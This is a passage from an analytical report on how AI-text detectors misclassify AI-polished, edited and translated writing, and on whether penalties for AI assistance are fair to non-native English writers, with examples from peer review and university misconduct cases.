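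Pangram reports that its test on school essays found no false positives in any ethnic or disability group, though Emily Bender distrusts that perfect result. Even a detector with the same error rate for every group can lead to unequal accusations if teachers check some groups' essays more often. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, and a teacher checks five essays by each white student and ten by each Black student. If the errors are independent, an honest white student has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag and an honest Black student has a 9.6% chance, about the same disparity as in the survey. A school could prevent this by checking everyone's work equally often, or by hiding students' names from whoever decides which essays to check.

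## How detectors treat text that AI has edited or translated

A model chose many of the words in the scientist's AI-polished paper, so a detector that flags it is not making the same error as one that flags a student's unaided essay. It is a mistake, though, to treat the flag as evidence that a model also supplied the paper's substance.

To enforce a rule that allows AI polishing but forbids AI generation, a detector has to estimate how much the model did, not only whether it was used. Such rules cover a lot of writing. According to an OpenAI study cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to edit, critique, translate or otherwise work on text the user already has.

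### Light polishing and earlier detectors

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested how detectors respond to different amounts of AI polishing. They took 300 human-written texts of six kinds, including speeches and paper abstracts, and had five language models polish each one to 11 degrees, ranging from "extremely minor" changes to changing 75% of the words. They discarded versions whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, then ran the resulting collection of about 14,700 texts, called APT-Eval, through 12 detectors.

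Detectors often flagged even the texts that AI had polished most lightly. GLTR, an early detector based on word probabilities, flagged about 7% of the unaided texts but 41% of those with "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. When Llama-2-7B, a small 2023 model, did the polishing, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the most lightly polished texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

Most of the detectors also flagged lightly and heavily polished texts at nearly the same rate. RoBERTa-large, a classifier trained on GPT-2 text, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of texts whether the AI was told to change 1% of the words or 75%. A university that allows AI proofreading but not AI rewriting could hardly use such detectors to tell the two apart.

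The Llama-2 results probably exaggerate the problem. Each model could have contributed 1,200 texts to that part of the collection, from 300 originals and four named degrees of polish. GPT-4o contributed 1,152 but Llama-2 only 744, presumably because many of its versions were dropped for losing too much of the original meaning. A model that follows instructions this badly may also have made large changes in the versions that were kept, including some labeled "extremely minor."

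The problem also affects Arabic text. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) tested Originality.ai on 100 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier. The detector recognised 92% of them as human. That fell to 12% after Mistral or Gemma-3 polished the articles with instructions to change about 10% of the text, but only to 90% after Claude 4 Sonnet did the same.

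One likely reason is that Claude changed less of the text. Across all 400 articles, Claude's versions shared 89% of their distinct words with the originals, compared with 65% for Mistral's and 45% for Gemma's. The exact detection figures may be unreliable, because the published results for 10% and 25% polishing are identical for all ten models, which would be very unlikely by chance.

### Estimating how much a model changed

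When a person and a model write separate paragraphs, a detector can in principle find the boundary between them. There is no such boundary when a model rephrases a person's paragraph, because every sentence combines the person's idea with the model's wording. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at Pangram, therefore trained a detector called EditLens to estimate how much a text differs from its human original.

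They began with human-written reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before 2022. Three language models edited these texts using a list of 303 instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". The researchers then measured how much each edit had changed. In one version of the method, a separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the size of the edit is:

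distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the original and the edited text

Identical texts have a distance of 0. Thai and colleagues treated anything below 0.03 as human-written, so that a corrected typo wouldn't count as AI editing. They then trained a language model to predict the distance using only the edited text, since a teacher or editor usually has no earlier draft to compare it with.

On a test set of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, EditLens classified 90% correctly, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for an earlier version of Pangram. It had some advantage because the test texts came from the same sources and models as its training texts. It did slightly worse on emails and on text from a model absent from its training data. On the AI-polished texts in APT-Eval, its scores rose with heavier polishing, whereas the earlier Pangram's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1.

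Thai and colleagues also applied nine built-in commands from the writing assistant Grammarly to human-written texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest EditLens scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest, which is roughly how a teacher would want the commands ranked. In another test, they edited the same texts five times in a row, and the average score rose with each edit. A writer who repeatedly asks a model for small improvements may therefore get a score that suggests heavy editing.

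The detector has no access to the original, so it can at best estimate the average distance between the final text and all the drafts that could have led to it. Two writers could arrive at the same paragraph with a model's help, one from a nearly finished draft and the other from a rough one, and they would get the same score. The size of a change also doesn't determine whether it was legitimate. A paper in which a model rephrased every clumsy sentence without adding an idea would probably get a higher score than one in which it inserted a single invented result and left the rest alone.

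*MixDetect* (2026) describes a more detailed method that scores each word. It measures separately how much of a text AI has edited and how heavily, then multiplies the two to get an overall figure. A paper gets 0.18 whether a model lightly edits 90% of it, with an intensity of 0.2, or rewrites 20% of it, with an intensity of 0.9. The overall figure therefore doesn't distinguish two cases that an editor would want to tell apart. Ordinary editing by people barely changed this figure, but it did change the scores of some of the free detectors in *Style as a Confound*.

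AI editing may be harder to recognise than full AI generation because it leaves fewer consistent traces. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports this for 14 measures of style, although some words still stood out. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

### Polished peer reviews

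Some conferences, including the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, let researchers who review each other's papers use a language model to polish a review but not to write one. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pangram 3.0, which is based on EditLens, could enforce such a rule. (The first author is not the Saha who worked on APT-Eval.)

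Saha and colleagues started with 3,499 human-written reviews of papers, all from 2017 or earlier. They used seven language models to polish these reviews or to write new ones with varying amounts of human input, which brought the collection to 50,156. They then tested Pangram, GPTZero and three open-source detectors. Both commercial products can return "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". On the harder part of the collection, with newer models and more varied prompts, they labelled these shares "AI":

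| Type of review | What the model received | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 0% | 1.0% |
| Polished | A human review, with instructions to improve the language and keep the content | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded from notes | The paper and the key points of a human review | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Generated with reviewing tips | The paper, the guidelines and general advice | 99.3% | 95.8% |
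| Generated from a basic prompt | The paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Across the last two rows, Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. The figures for polished reviews matter most to an honest reviewer. They exclude "Mixed" verdicts, so a conference that ignored those verdicts would still wrongly accuse about 3% of the people who had followed its rule. Saha and colleagues checked the flagged reviews by hand to make sure the models had not added new technical points.

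The risk depended heavily on which model polished the text. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3. For GPTZero, the rates were 1.3% and 9.2%. Under a rule that allows polishing without naming a model, reviewers who used Qwen-3 would therefore be more likely to be flagged than those who used GPT-5, even though both groups had followed the rule.

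When asked to polish a review, models often added new content if the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit or didn't tell them to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished with such prompts as "AI". These flags are harder to dismiss as errors because the model had supplied some of the substance, though the reviewer may not have noticed.

A reviewer who worries about being flagged can also make it more likely by running her polished review through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text to evade detectors. Humanizing raised the share of reviews that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3% to 66%, while Pangram's rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

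The open-source detectors did not offer a better compromise. Fast-DetectGPT caught about 70% of the generated reviews and flagged 4.6% of the polished ones. Binoculars flagged almost no polished reviews but caught only about 22% of the generated ones. Saha and colleagues also trained their own classifier on peer reviews. It flagged only 1.4% of the polished reviews when trained on text from the same models. But when they left Qwen-3 out of the training data, it flagged 11.5% of the reviews Qwen-3 had polished, and a conference can't know in advance which models its reviewers will use.

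Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations of misconduct. That assumes every reviewer polishes their reviews with AI. If a third did, there would still be about 750.

The share of accusations that are correct depends on how many reviews AI polished compared with how many it generated. Suppose AI generated 2,000 of 10,000 reviews and polished 3,000. At the measured rates, Pangram would label about 1,966 generated reviews and 93 polished ones as AI, so 95% of the accusations would be correct. If AI had generated only 100 and polished 5,000, Pangram would label about 98 generated reviews and 155 polished ones as AI, and most of the accused would have followed the rule.

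Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce rules that let reviewers use AI only to polish their writing. Their conclusion is convincing if an "AI" verdict leads straight to a penalty. An error rate of 3% is less serious if the verdict only prompts a senior colleague to read the review closely, which is roughly how ICLR used detection tools in 2026.

They also cast doubt on Pangram's widely reported estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. Polishing alone could explain little of that figure, since a 3% error rate would add at most about three percentage points. Reviews that AI expanded from a person's notes are a bigger problem, because Pangram labels nearly all of them "AI" even though the judgments may be the reviewer's own.

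Pangram says version 4 of its detector, released after this test, can distinguish lightly polished text from fully generated text, according to The Decoder.

Detectors can flag other kinds of text much more often. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Saha and colleagues, who counted only "AI" labels, because this test counted every score above 0.5 as a flag. The models may also have changed the abstracts more than the texts in Saha and colleagues' study. Still, a journal that used the 0.5 cut-off would flag a large share of authors who had asked only for light editing.

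### Grammar checkers and translation

Saha and colleagues also tested narrower kinds of help. They ran 100 human reviews through Grammarly's proofreader and accepted every suggestion. Pangram labelled 89 of the results "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". This is encouraging, but a detector that labels 3.1% of such reviews "AI" would still have about a 4% chance of labelling none of 100 that way. When the researchers asked language models to polish reviews in a particular style, such as British English with short sentences, Pangram labelled 2.4% "AI".

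Translation is harder for detectors to handle than editing. Suppose a chemist writes a paper in Japanese and has a model translate it. All the ideas are hers, but the model chose nearly all the English words. A method like EditLens has no English original to compare with the translation. The model changed almost none of the meaning but all of the wording, so the result would depend on which of the two the method measured.

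Saha and colleagues knew of no public collection of peer reviews in languages other than English, so they translated English reviews into German, Chinese and Japanese and back, using Google Translate in one direction and DeepL in the other. Pangram labelled about 1% of the results "AI" for the best combination of language and translator, and at least 4.5% for the worst.

Real translations could have higher or lower rates. These reviews went through two machine translations instead of one, which gave the software more chances to change the wording. But they began as English prose and may have kept some of its structure. A chatbot might smooth the text further while translating it.

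Version 3.0 of Pangram counted translation as light AI assistance, according to The Decoder, but *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for version 4.1 puts AI translations out of scope. An editor who rejects the chemist's paper based on an "AI" verdict would be using the detector for something its maker doesn't say it can do.

### From one window to a whole paper

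The 3% rate for polished reviews should not be applied to research papers. The reviews averaged about 350 words, so most of them fitted into a single window, the stretch of text that a detector scores at once. A paper has many windows, and its overall verdict depends on how many of them the detector flags.

Suppose a polished paper has 20 windows, each with a 3.1% chance of being labeled "AI". If the errors are independent, a journal that rejects papers for a single flagged window would reject 47% of such papers, while one that requires at least half the windows to be flagged would reject about one in nine billion.

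But errors in the same paper are probably not independent. An author has one style and usually one polishing model, and if that combination causes the detector to misclassify one window, it may do so in most of them. In the extreme case, the detector gets either every window in a paper right or every window wrong, and 3.1% of polished papers would have all their windows flagged. The true rate for a rule based on half the windows could lie anywhere between the rate for independent errors and 3.1%, and the test on short reviews can't narrow that range.

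Saha and colleagues raise this point about the 178 position papers that NeurIPS rejected, and say their results do not necessarily contradict those decisions. The conference's chairs ran their own test of how Pangram treats different kinds of editing, and they required many flagged windows before rejecting a paper.

A detector can also classify the same sentence differently when the text around it changes, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes. An author who appeals against a flagged passage might get a different result by submitting it with a different neighbouring paragraph.

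### Heavy AI use that passes as human

Detectors can also be too lenient about edited text. A researcher ran 81 sample essays, some only partly human-written, through Turnitin. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), the results suggest that detectors may overstate minor AI use and undercount heavier use. If so, a student who used AI to fix a few sentences could appear to have used it more than one who had it write several paragraphs.

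Similarly, on APT-Eval, several detectors, including DetectGPT and GLTR, flagged fewer texts with major polishing than with extremely minor polishing. On average, detectors also flagged paper abstracts less often as the larger models polished them more heavily. Saha and Feizi think this is probably because these models produce more human-sounding prose when they have more freedom to rewrite.

Detectors can also miss passages written entirely by a model when they appear in a longer document. Pangram 4.1 classified a 2024 journal article as 93% human, although the article attributed many passages to ChatGPT. Pangram labelled some segments containing these passages as human with high confidence. The article also contained plenty of human writing, and a single document can't show how common the error is.

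Some researchers want detectors to report who created a text separately from who edited it. *Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, proposes four categories, which separate human writing polished by a model from AI writing that someone has disguised as human. Both combine human and AI work, but most rules treat the first as a much smaller offence, if they treat it as one at all.

### Why a total ban is easier to enforce

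Saha and colleagues consider a complete ban on AI easier to enforce than a rule that allows only polishing. Under a ban, a detector doesn't have to distinguish polished reviews from generated ones, because both break the rule, and a conference can treat "Mixed" verdicts as violations too. Pangram labeled none of the reviews written without AI as "AI" or "Mixed", and it gave one of those labels to 93% of generated reviews that a humanizer had disguised.

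However, counting "Mixed" verdicts as positives can put people who write without AI at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. When Isley and colleagues counted them for admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they also accepted less confident verdicts. Pangram's own figures for version 3.0, which The Decoder published, show a similar increase. That version labelled 0.0064% of human essays fully AI-generated, but about 0.16%, 25 times as many, as having at least slight AI involvement.

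The label an accuser sees may also depend on whether they pay for the detector. Pangram 3.0 showed free users the label "Human" for lightly assisted text and "AI-generated" for moderately assisted text, while paying users could see all four categories. The company acknowledged that the boundaries between the categories are "more of an art than a science".

A ban would also catch polishing inconsistently. Pangram labelled 75% of the polished reviews "Human", while GPTZero gave that label to only 10.5%, so whether a reviewer was caught would depend largely on which detector the conference used. Reviewers who obeyed the ban would lose the help even though many others might keep using it undetected.

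ICML, another machine-learning conference, had two policies for reviewers in 2026. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the stricter one prohibited language models but made an exception for inadvertent use in tools such as spelling and grammar checkers. Pangram labelled 11 of the 100 Grammarly-edited reviews "Mixed", so a conference that punished every "Mixed" verdict could punish people for using a tool it allows. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken its rules. ICML caught those reviewers with instructions hidden in the papers they were reviewing, not with a detector.

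A total ban has little effect on a fluent native speaker, who can write a clear review without a model. A reviewer who is less confident in English has to spend longer on it, find a colleague to help or pay an editor. ICML's other policy, which let reviewers polish their reviews with a model, is better for her. But a conference that allows polishing and still wants to punish generated reviews has to tell polished reviews from generated ones, and a detector's "AI" verdict is not enough to do that.

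## Whether a correct flag justifies a penalty

Many penalties on AI-assisted text could be unfair even if a detector never flagged anyone who wrote without AI and measured exactly how much of everyone else's wording came from a model. A correct flag shows only that a model helped, and some writers need that help much more than others.

According to the disparate-impact argument, writing in a second language takes more effort than writing in a first, and AI reduces that effort. A ban on AI assistance therefore mostly burdens second-language writers, who have to make the extra effort again.

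Suppose a native speaker needs 100 hours to write a paper and a colleague writing in her second language needs 150. If AI saves the native speaker 10 hours and his colleague 45, they need 90 and 105. A ban would remove those savings and widen the gap between them from 15 hours to 50. The savings are hypothetical, but the 50% gap is close to one researchers have measured.

### What it costs to write in a second language

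Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023). Among those who had published only one paper in English, non-native speakers from countries with moderate average English proficiency, such as Spain, took about 51% longer than native speakers to write a first draft. Those from countries with low proficiency, such as Japan, took about 30% longer to write a first draft and 91% longer to read a paper.

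More than a third of the non-native speakers in this group had had a paper rejected because of their English, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 43% said journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3% of native speakers.

These findings are self-reported, and a researcher may blame her English for a rejection that had other causes. Oddly, the writing gap was also smaller for countries with lower English proficiency. Among experienced researchers the gap disappeared, perhaps because many who struggled had already left science. Still, non-native speakers estimated that they would write the same paper faster in their own language than native speakers wrote theirs in English, which suggests that language is the main obstacle.

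Some of these writers could turn to human editors and translators instead of AI, but Amano and colleagues found that access to such help depends partly on money. In their survey, Japanese researchers tended to pay for professional editing, while researchers from Bangladesh and Nepal had neither paid nor unpaid help with most of their papers. Amano and colleagues want journals to allow AI proofreading for this reason.

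A ban is also harder to defend when journals allow human editing. A journal that accepts a manuscript after a paid editor has rewritten its sentences can't consistently reject another because its author didn't choose every word. But a good editor asks what an unclear sentence means, whereas a model may guess or add content, as Saha and colleagues found with loosely worded prompts, so an author who uses a model has to check the result more carefully.

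### Who gains from AI help

Many people who ask ChatGPT for help with writing already have a text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations by topic and found that 28.1% of messages concerned writing. Just over half of these were requests to edit or critique the user's own text (10.6% of all messages) or to translate (4.5%). These figures don't show whether non-native writers rely on this help more than others.

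Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that point in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, for signs of AI help. They then compared each scientist's output before and after their first abstract with these signs to the output of similar scientists whose abstracts showed none.

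Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most. In a repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, their output rose by 43%, compared with 24% for scientists with European names in English-speaking countries. In a social-science repository, the figures were 89% and 46%.

Names and institutions are a rough guide to a person's first language. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the method can only identify someone as an AI user when she posts a paper, which is more likely in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

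He and Bu (2025) estimated in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that AI text has grown faster since 2023 in papers from non-English-speaking countries. Their method might mistake some non-native English for AI text, but that alone wouldn't explain the growth. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models reshape the language of science* that the language of abstracts changed most among scholars working in non-native English contexts, especially those whose languages differ most from English.

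A defender of penalties could accept all this and reply that the problem is too many papers. That reply has some merit, since more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Lin and colleagues also warn that the more complex vocabulary may make science harder for the public to read. But a scientist can spend the hours she saves on another experiment instead of another paper, and a ban would take those hours from her too.

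### The cost to reviewers

The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track object that a model's smooth prose can differ greatly from what the authors meant, so reviewers spend time on claims nobody intended. If the text is good, it is unclear how much credit the author deserves. The chairs also see little benefit to the research community from heavy AI use in position papers, which consist mainly of argument.

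This objection would remain even with a perfect detector, because it could detect that a model had reworded 80% of a paper, but not whether the author had read and agreed with every sentence.

The objection is strongest for papers that a model drafted from a few notes. It is weaker when the author wrote a complete draft first, because the author has already worked out the claims and can check the model's version against that draft. Confusing English also takes reviewers longer to read, so a ban on polishing could give them more work on some papers.

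The chairs' rule permits light copy-editing, so it does little harm to a non-native writer who needs a few corrections. But it treats translation as borderline, which puts someone who can write the paper only in Japanese at much more risk, although her Japanese draft would be good evidence that the ideas are hers.

### Honesty about authorship

Whitcomb does not object to people reading and enjoying AI writing, but argues that "presenting AI writing as your own work is a form of fraud". On this view, the harm is the deception, even if the text is excellent and nobody wastes time on it.

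Whether AI-assisted text deceives a reader depends on what she takes the author's name to mean. Readers of a personal essay usually assume that the author chose the sentences, while readers of a chemistry paper mostly assume that the named authors did the work and stand behind the conclusions. That second assumption can be true even if a model chose most of the words.

The blogger kellywebbdavies compares AI rewording to translation, and points out that people whose writing is translated keep authorship of their ideas. The comparison is good, but it also supports Whitcomb's position, because published translations usually name the translator. It supports telling readers about the AI at least as much as it supports using it.

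### Effort as a sign of quality

Another objection is that editors could once treat good prose as a sign of careful research, because a team that had taken trouble over its sentences had probably taken trouble over its experiments too. With AI, a team can write good prose with almost no effort.

Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence that this signal is no longer reliable. They scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

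In theory, a ban with a perfect detector could make polished prose a sign of care again. But polished prose also depends on fluency in English, so the ban would also restore a bias against non-native speakers. *Science over language*, a commentary on scientific publishing, describes how reviewers and editors often judge a study to be weaker science when its English falls short of native fluency.

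Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on the author's reputation and institution. A little-known researcher in Dhaka could then be worse off than before, even with perfect English. Whether AI help makes publishing fairer therefore depends partly on what editors use in place of style.

### The best workshop papers

If AI-written papers are usually bad, it might seem reasonable to penalise them without assessing each one. Some of the clearest evidence that they are usually bad comes from a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Its chairs ran Pangram on all 801 papers submitted in 2026. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, had less than a quarter of their passages flagged. Rejected papers contained the most flagged text.

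Part of this pattern comes from how the chairs selected papers. They used Pangram's scores for the abstracts to help choose which papers to consider rejecting without review, so the papers rejected at that stage naturally had high scores. But they rejected only 59 papers this way, and the pattern also held among papers that went to reviewers.

Those reviewers could see the prose, and some may have marked papers down for sounding like AI. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers that received both human and AI-generated reviews, recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-generated reviews. The scores therefore aren't a pure measure of quality, though the gap doesn't show which reviews were right.

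The most likely explanation for most of the correlation is that AI lets people with little to report produce something that looks like a paper. That is a good reason to worry about the number of papers, but it doesn't mean that AI made any particular paper worse or that its author did anything wrong.

Suppose 200 of 800 papers are heavily AI-written. Of those 200, 20 are good (10%), compared with 210 of the other 600 (35%). Rejecting all 200 would save reviewers a quarter of their work but would also lose 20 good papers. An editor who has read one of those 20 has no reason to reject it because of the other 180.

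The workshop's chairs don't favour a ban on AI writing assistance, which they consider especially useful for researchers whose first language isn't English. They think authors should know what is in their papers and be able to defend it.

### The purpose of the text

Whether AI help is legitimate depends on what the reader needs the text to show. A model that corrects the articles and verb endings in a research paper makes it easier to read without changing the findings. If it makes the same corrections in an English test, the examiner can no longer tell how well the candidate writes English.

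| Text | What the reader needs it to show | Effect of AI grammar correction | Effect of full generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English test | How well the candidate writes English | Defeats the purpose | Defeats the purpose |
| History essay | What the student understands and can argue | Little, unless the marks cover English | Defeats the purpose |
| Research paper | What the authors found and whether it holds up | Harmless if the authors check it | Leaves reviewers unsure what the authors have checked |
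| Product review | What someone thought after using the product | Harmless | Deceptive if nobody used it |

A rule can burden non-native writers more than native writers and still be fair. A ban on AI in an English test burdens non-native writers more than almost any other rule, but it is fair because the test measures their English. An institution that imposes such an unequal burden needs a good reason for the rule, and should look for a less burdensome rule that would serve the same purpose. A history department that wants to know whether students can build an argument has a good reason to ban generated essays, but a much weaker one to ban grammar correction.

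Even a perfect detector couldn't make this distinction, since the corrected sentence could be identical in the test and in the paper.

### Whether disclosure solves the problem

If writers disclosed their AI use, that could answer the objection that it is dishonest, and they could keep using it. But readers may think less of writers who admit to using AI.

In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people rated the same human-written news article. Some versions included a statement that the author had used AI tools, and the author's apparent race and gender varied. The statement lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the reduction didn't differ significantly by race or gender. 79% of participants correctly remembered whether the article had an AI statement, so the effect on people who noticed it may be larger.

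Two language models gave similar penalties. When the article did not disclose AI use, one model rated Black authors higher and the other rated women higher, but these advantages largely disappeared when it did. This could matter where employers or schools use models to assess writing.

The experiment didn't vary the author's first language, so it can't show whether readers treat native and non-native writers the same way. Even if every writer who discloses AI help receives the same penalty, non-native writers could lose more on average. If 60% of them disclose and 20% of native speakers do, their average loss will be three times as large.

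Readers also distinguish between kinds of help. For *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories that people had written alone, with AI editing or from an AI draft. Raters gave both essays and stories lower scores when told that the writer had started from an AI draft. Telling them about AI editing lowered the scores of stories but had no significant effect on argumentative essays. The essay result is encouraging for the scientist who used AI to polish a paper, though all the writers in the study had English as their main language.

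When raters knew how each essay had been written, they also placed fewer essays drafted by AI in the top 10%. Writers who use AI only for editing could therefore benefit if everyone disclosed honestly.

The penalty is larger when readers expect something personal. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) showed 261 people in Japan AI-written texts, then told them that AI had produced or edited anywhere from none to all of the sentences. The higher the stated share, the more participants' opinion of the author fell. Trust and liking fell most for messages such as letters to friends. Participants who complained about a lack of effort had mostly been told that AI was responsible for at least half the text, while many found smaller amounts of help acceptable.

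Other studies differ on how general the penalty is. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes a persistent penalty for creative writing across 16 experiments with 27,000 participants. But *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, found that readers did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew its origin.

In practice, few scientists disclose their use of AI. He and Bu found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had AI policies, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI writing help in their methods or acknowledgements. They estimated that by early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. They may have missed some disclosures, since a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms, but this could hardly explain such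 a large gap.

An author who discloses AI use when almost nobody else does may look like an unusually heavy user. She also can't be sure what the disclosure should say. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, an interview study of journal editors, found that they disagreed about how much detail they wanted and that vague statements made them suspicious. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* notes that guidelines don't cover how disclosure will affect the assessment of an author's work. It adds that editors may also wonder why someone with awkward English didn't use AI.

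Writers who let AI take the lead may be the least willing to disclose it, even though readers most want them to. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026), a study of 727 people, found that readers generally considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the AI had taken the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less.

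A narrower duty to disclose would spare non-native writers a possible penalty for routine corrections, while still informing readers about the help most likely to affect what a paper claims. Springer Nature, for example, no longer requires authors to declare AI copy-editing, according to *Current developments of Psychological Research and the use of AI*, a journal editorial. The exemption covers improvements to grammar, style and tone in human-written text, but not the creation of content, and a person must take responsibility for the final version.

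### The four test cases with a perfect detector

A detector that made no errors would never flag a student who writes her term paper unaided in her second language. A total ban on AI assistance could still burden her, because she may have spent extra evenings on grammar that a model could have fixed in minutes. That work is part of the purpose of an English course, but an economics department should have a reason for requiring it.

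A correct flag wouldn't justify rejecting the scientist's paper if she can answer for every sentence. A journal could reasonably ask her to confirm that she has checked the edited text, and to disclose the help if its readers would care. If she knowingly breaks a clear rule and then lies about it, the journal has a separate complaint against her, even if the rule is too strict.

It is fair to penalize a student who hands in a generated essay, whatever his first language, because he has misled his teacher about what he learned. Difficulty with English might be a reason to let him polish his own draft with AI or take an oral exam, but not to give him credit for an argument he didn't make.

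The operator's fake reviews also deserve a penalty, but the flag is a poor reason for it. A customer who bought a kettle, used it for a month and had a model tidy up her complaint might get a flag too. Her review is honest, and a site that removed it for its wording would lose information its readers came for.

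## Accusations in universities

After a detector flags a student's work, a lecturer has to report it and an official has to accept the report before the university can fail or suspend the student. The student usually gets a chance to answer and to appeal. In principle these steps filter out the detector's mistakes, so honest students depend on them as well as on a low false-positive rate.

### One essay at Adelphi University

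According to the judge in Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*), Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in a history essay on 7 November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's own support programme.

1. On 17 November his professor gave the essay a zero.
2. On 20 November the two met, and the professor reported him to the academic integrity officer, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby objected in writing the same day. He included results from two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance that AI had written the essay.
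3. On 3 December the officer notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation. He had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would block his registration.
4. On 4 December the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible".
5. On 5 December Newby appealed. Two days later the same officer turned him down.

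Marber annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She ruled that the professor's email undermined the accusation and that the officer had not considered Newby's evidence. Adelphi had also denied him an adviser of his choice, to which he was entitled under its code. She saw little point in an appeal to the person who had made the decision.

The judge did not decide whether Newby had used AI. CBS News reported that the court found he had not used AI, but she reviewed only whether Adelphi had acted rationally and followed its own rules. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that the professor had also considered the essay's content and drawn on ten years of grading. The essay's detector scores, one of 100% and two of 0%, show only that at least one detector was wrong.

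The penalty was only a workshop, but CBS News reported that a second offence could have meant expulsion, and a student can be flagged again even after being cleared. In *AI and academic misconduct*, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes an autistic student whose university had already accepted that one flagged essay was human-written when the same software flagged another. The case is one of several summaries the office published in July 2025.

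### How the burden of proof shifts

Under the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Casework note*, the responsibility for proving misconduct formally rests on the university, "not on the student to disprove it". The usual standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. Whether a flag alone could meet that standard depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI use is.

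A university shifts the burden of proof to the student when it treats an AI-detection score as something the student must explain away. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported that integrity officers at Australian Catholic University (ACU) had asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. The university said it no longer did this. When a paramedic student whose essay Turnitin had scored as 84% AI asked for further evidence against him, the university sent him a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

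Students find it hard to contest a percentage score, especially when they haven't seen it. In one of the British cases, an international student had to attend an oral examination (a viva) after Turnitin flagged her coursework. Nobody showed her the evidence beforehand, and the examiners asked about the subject but not about how she had worked. She said that she had forgotten some of the material because so much time had passed, and that she had used Grammarly believing second-language students were allowed to. The university gave her a zero. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld her complaint and recommended that the university offer to reconsider the case.

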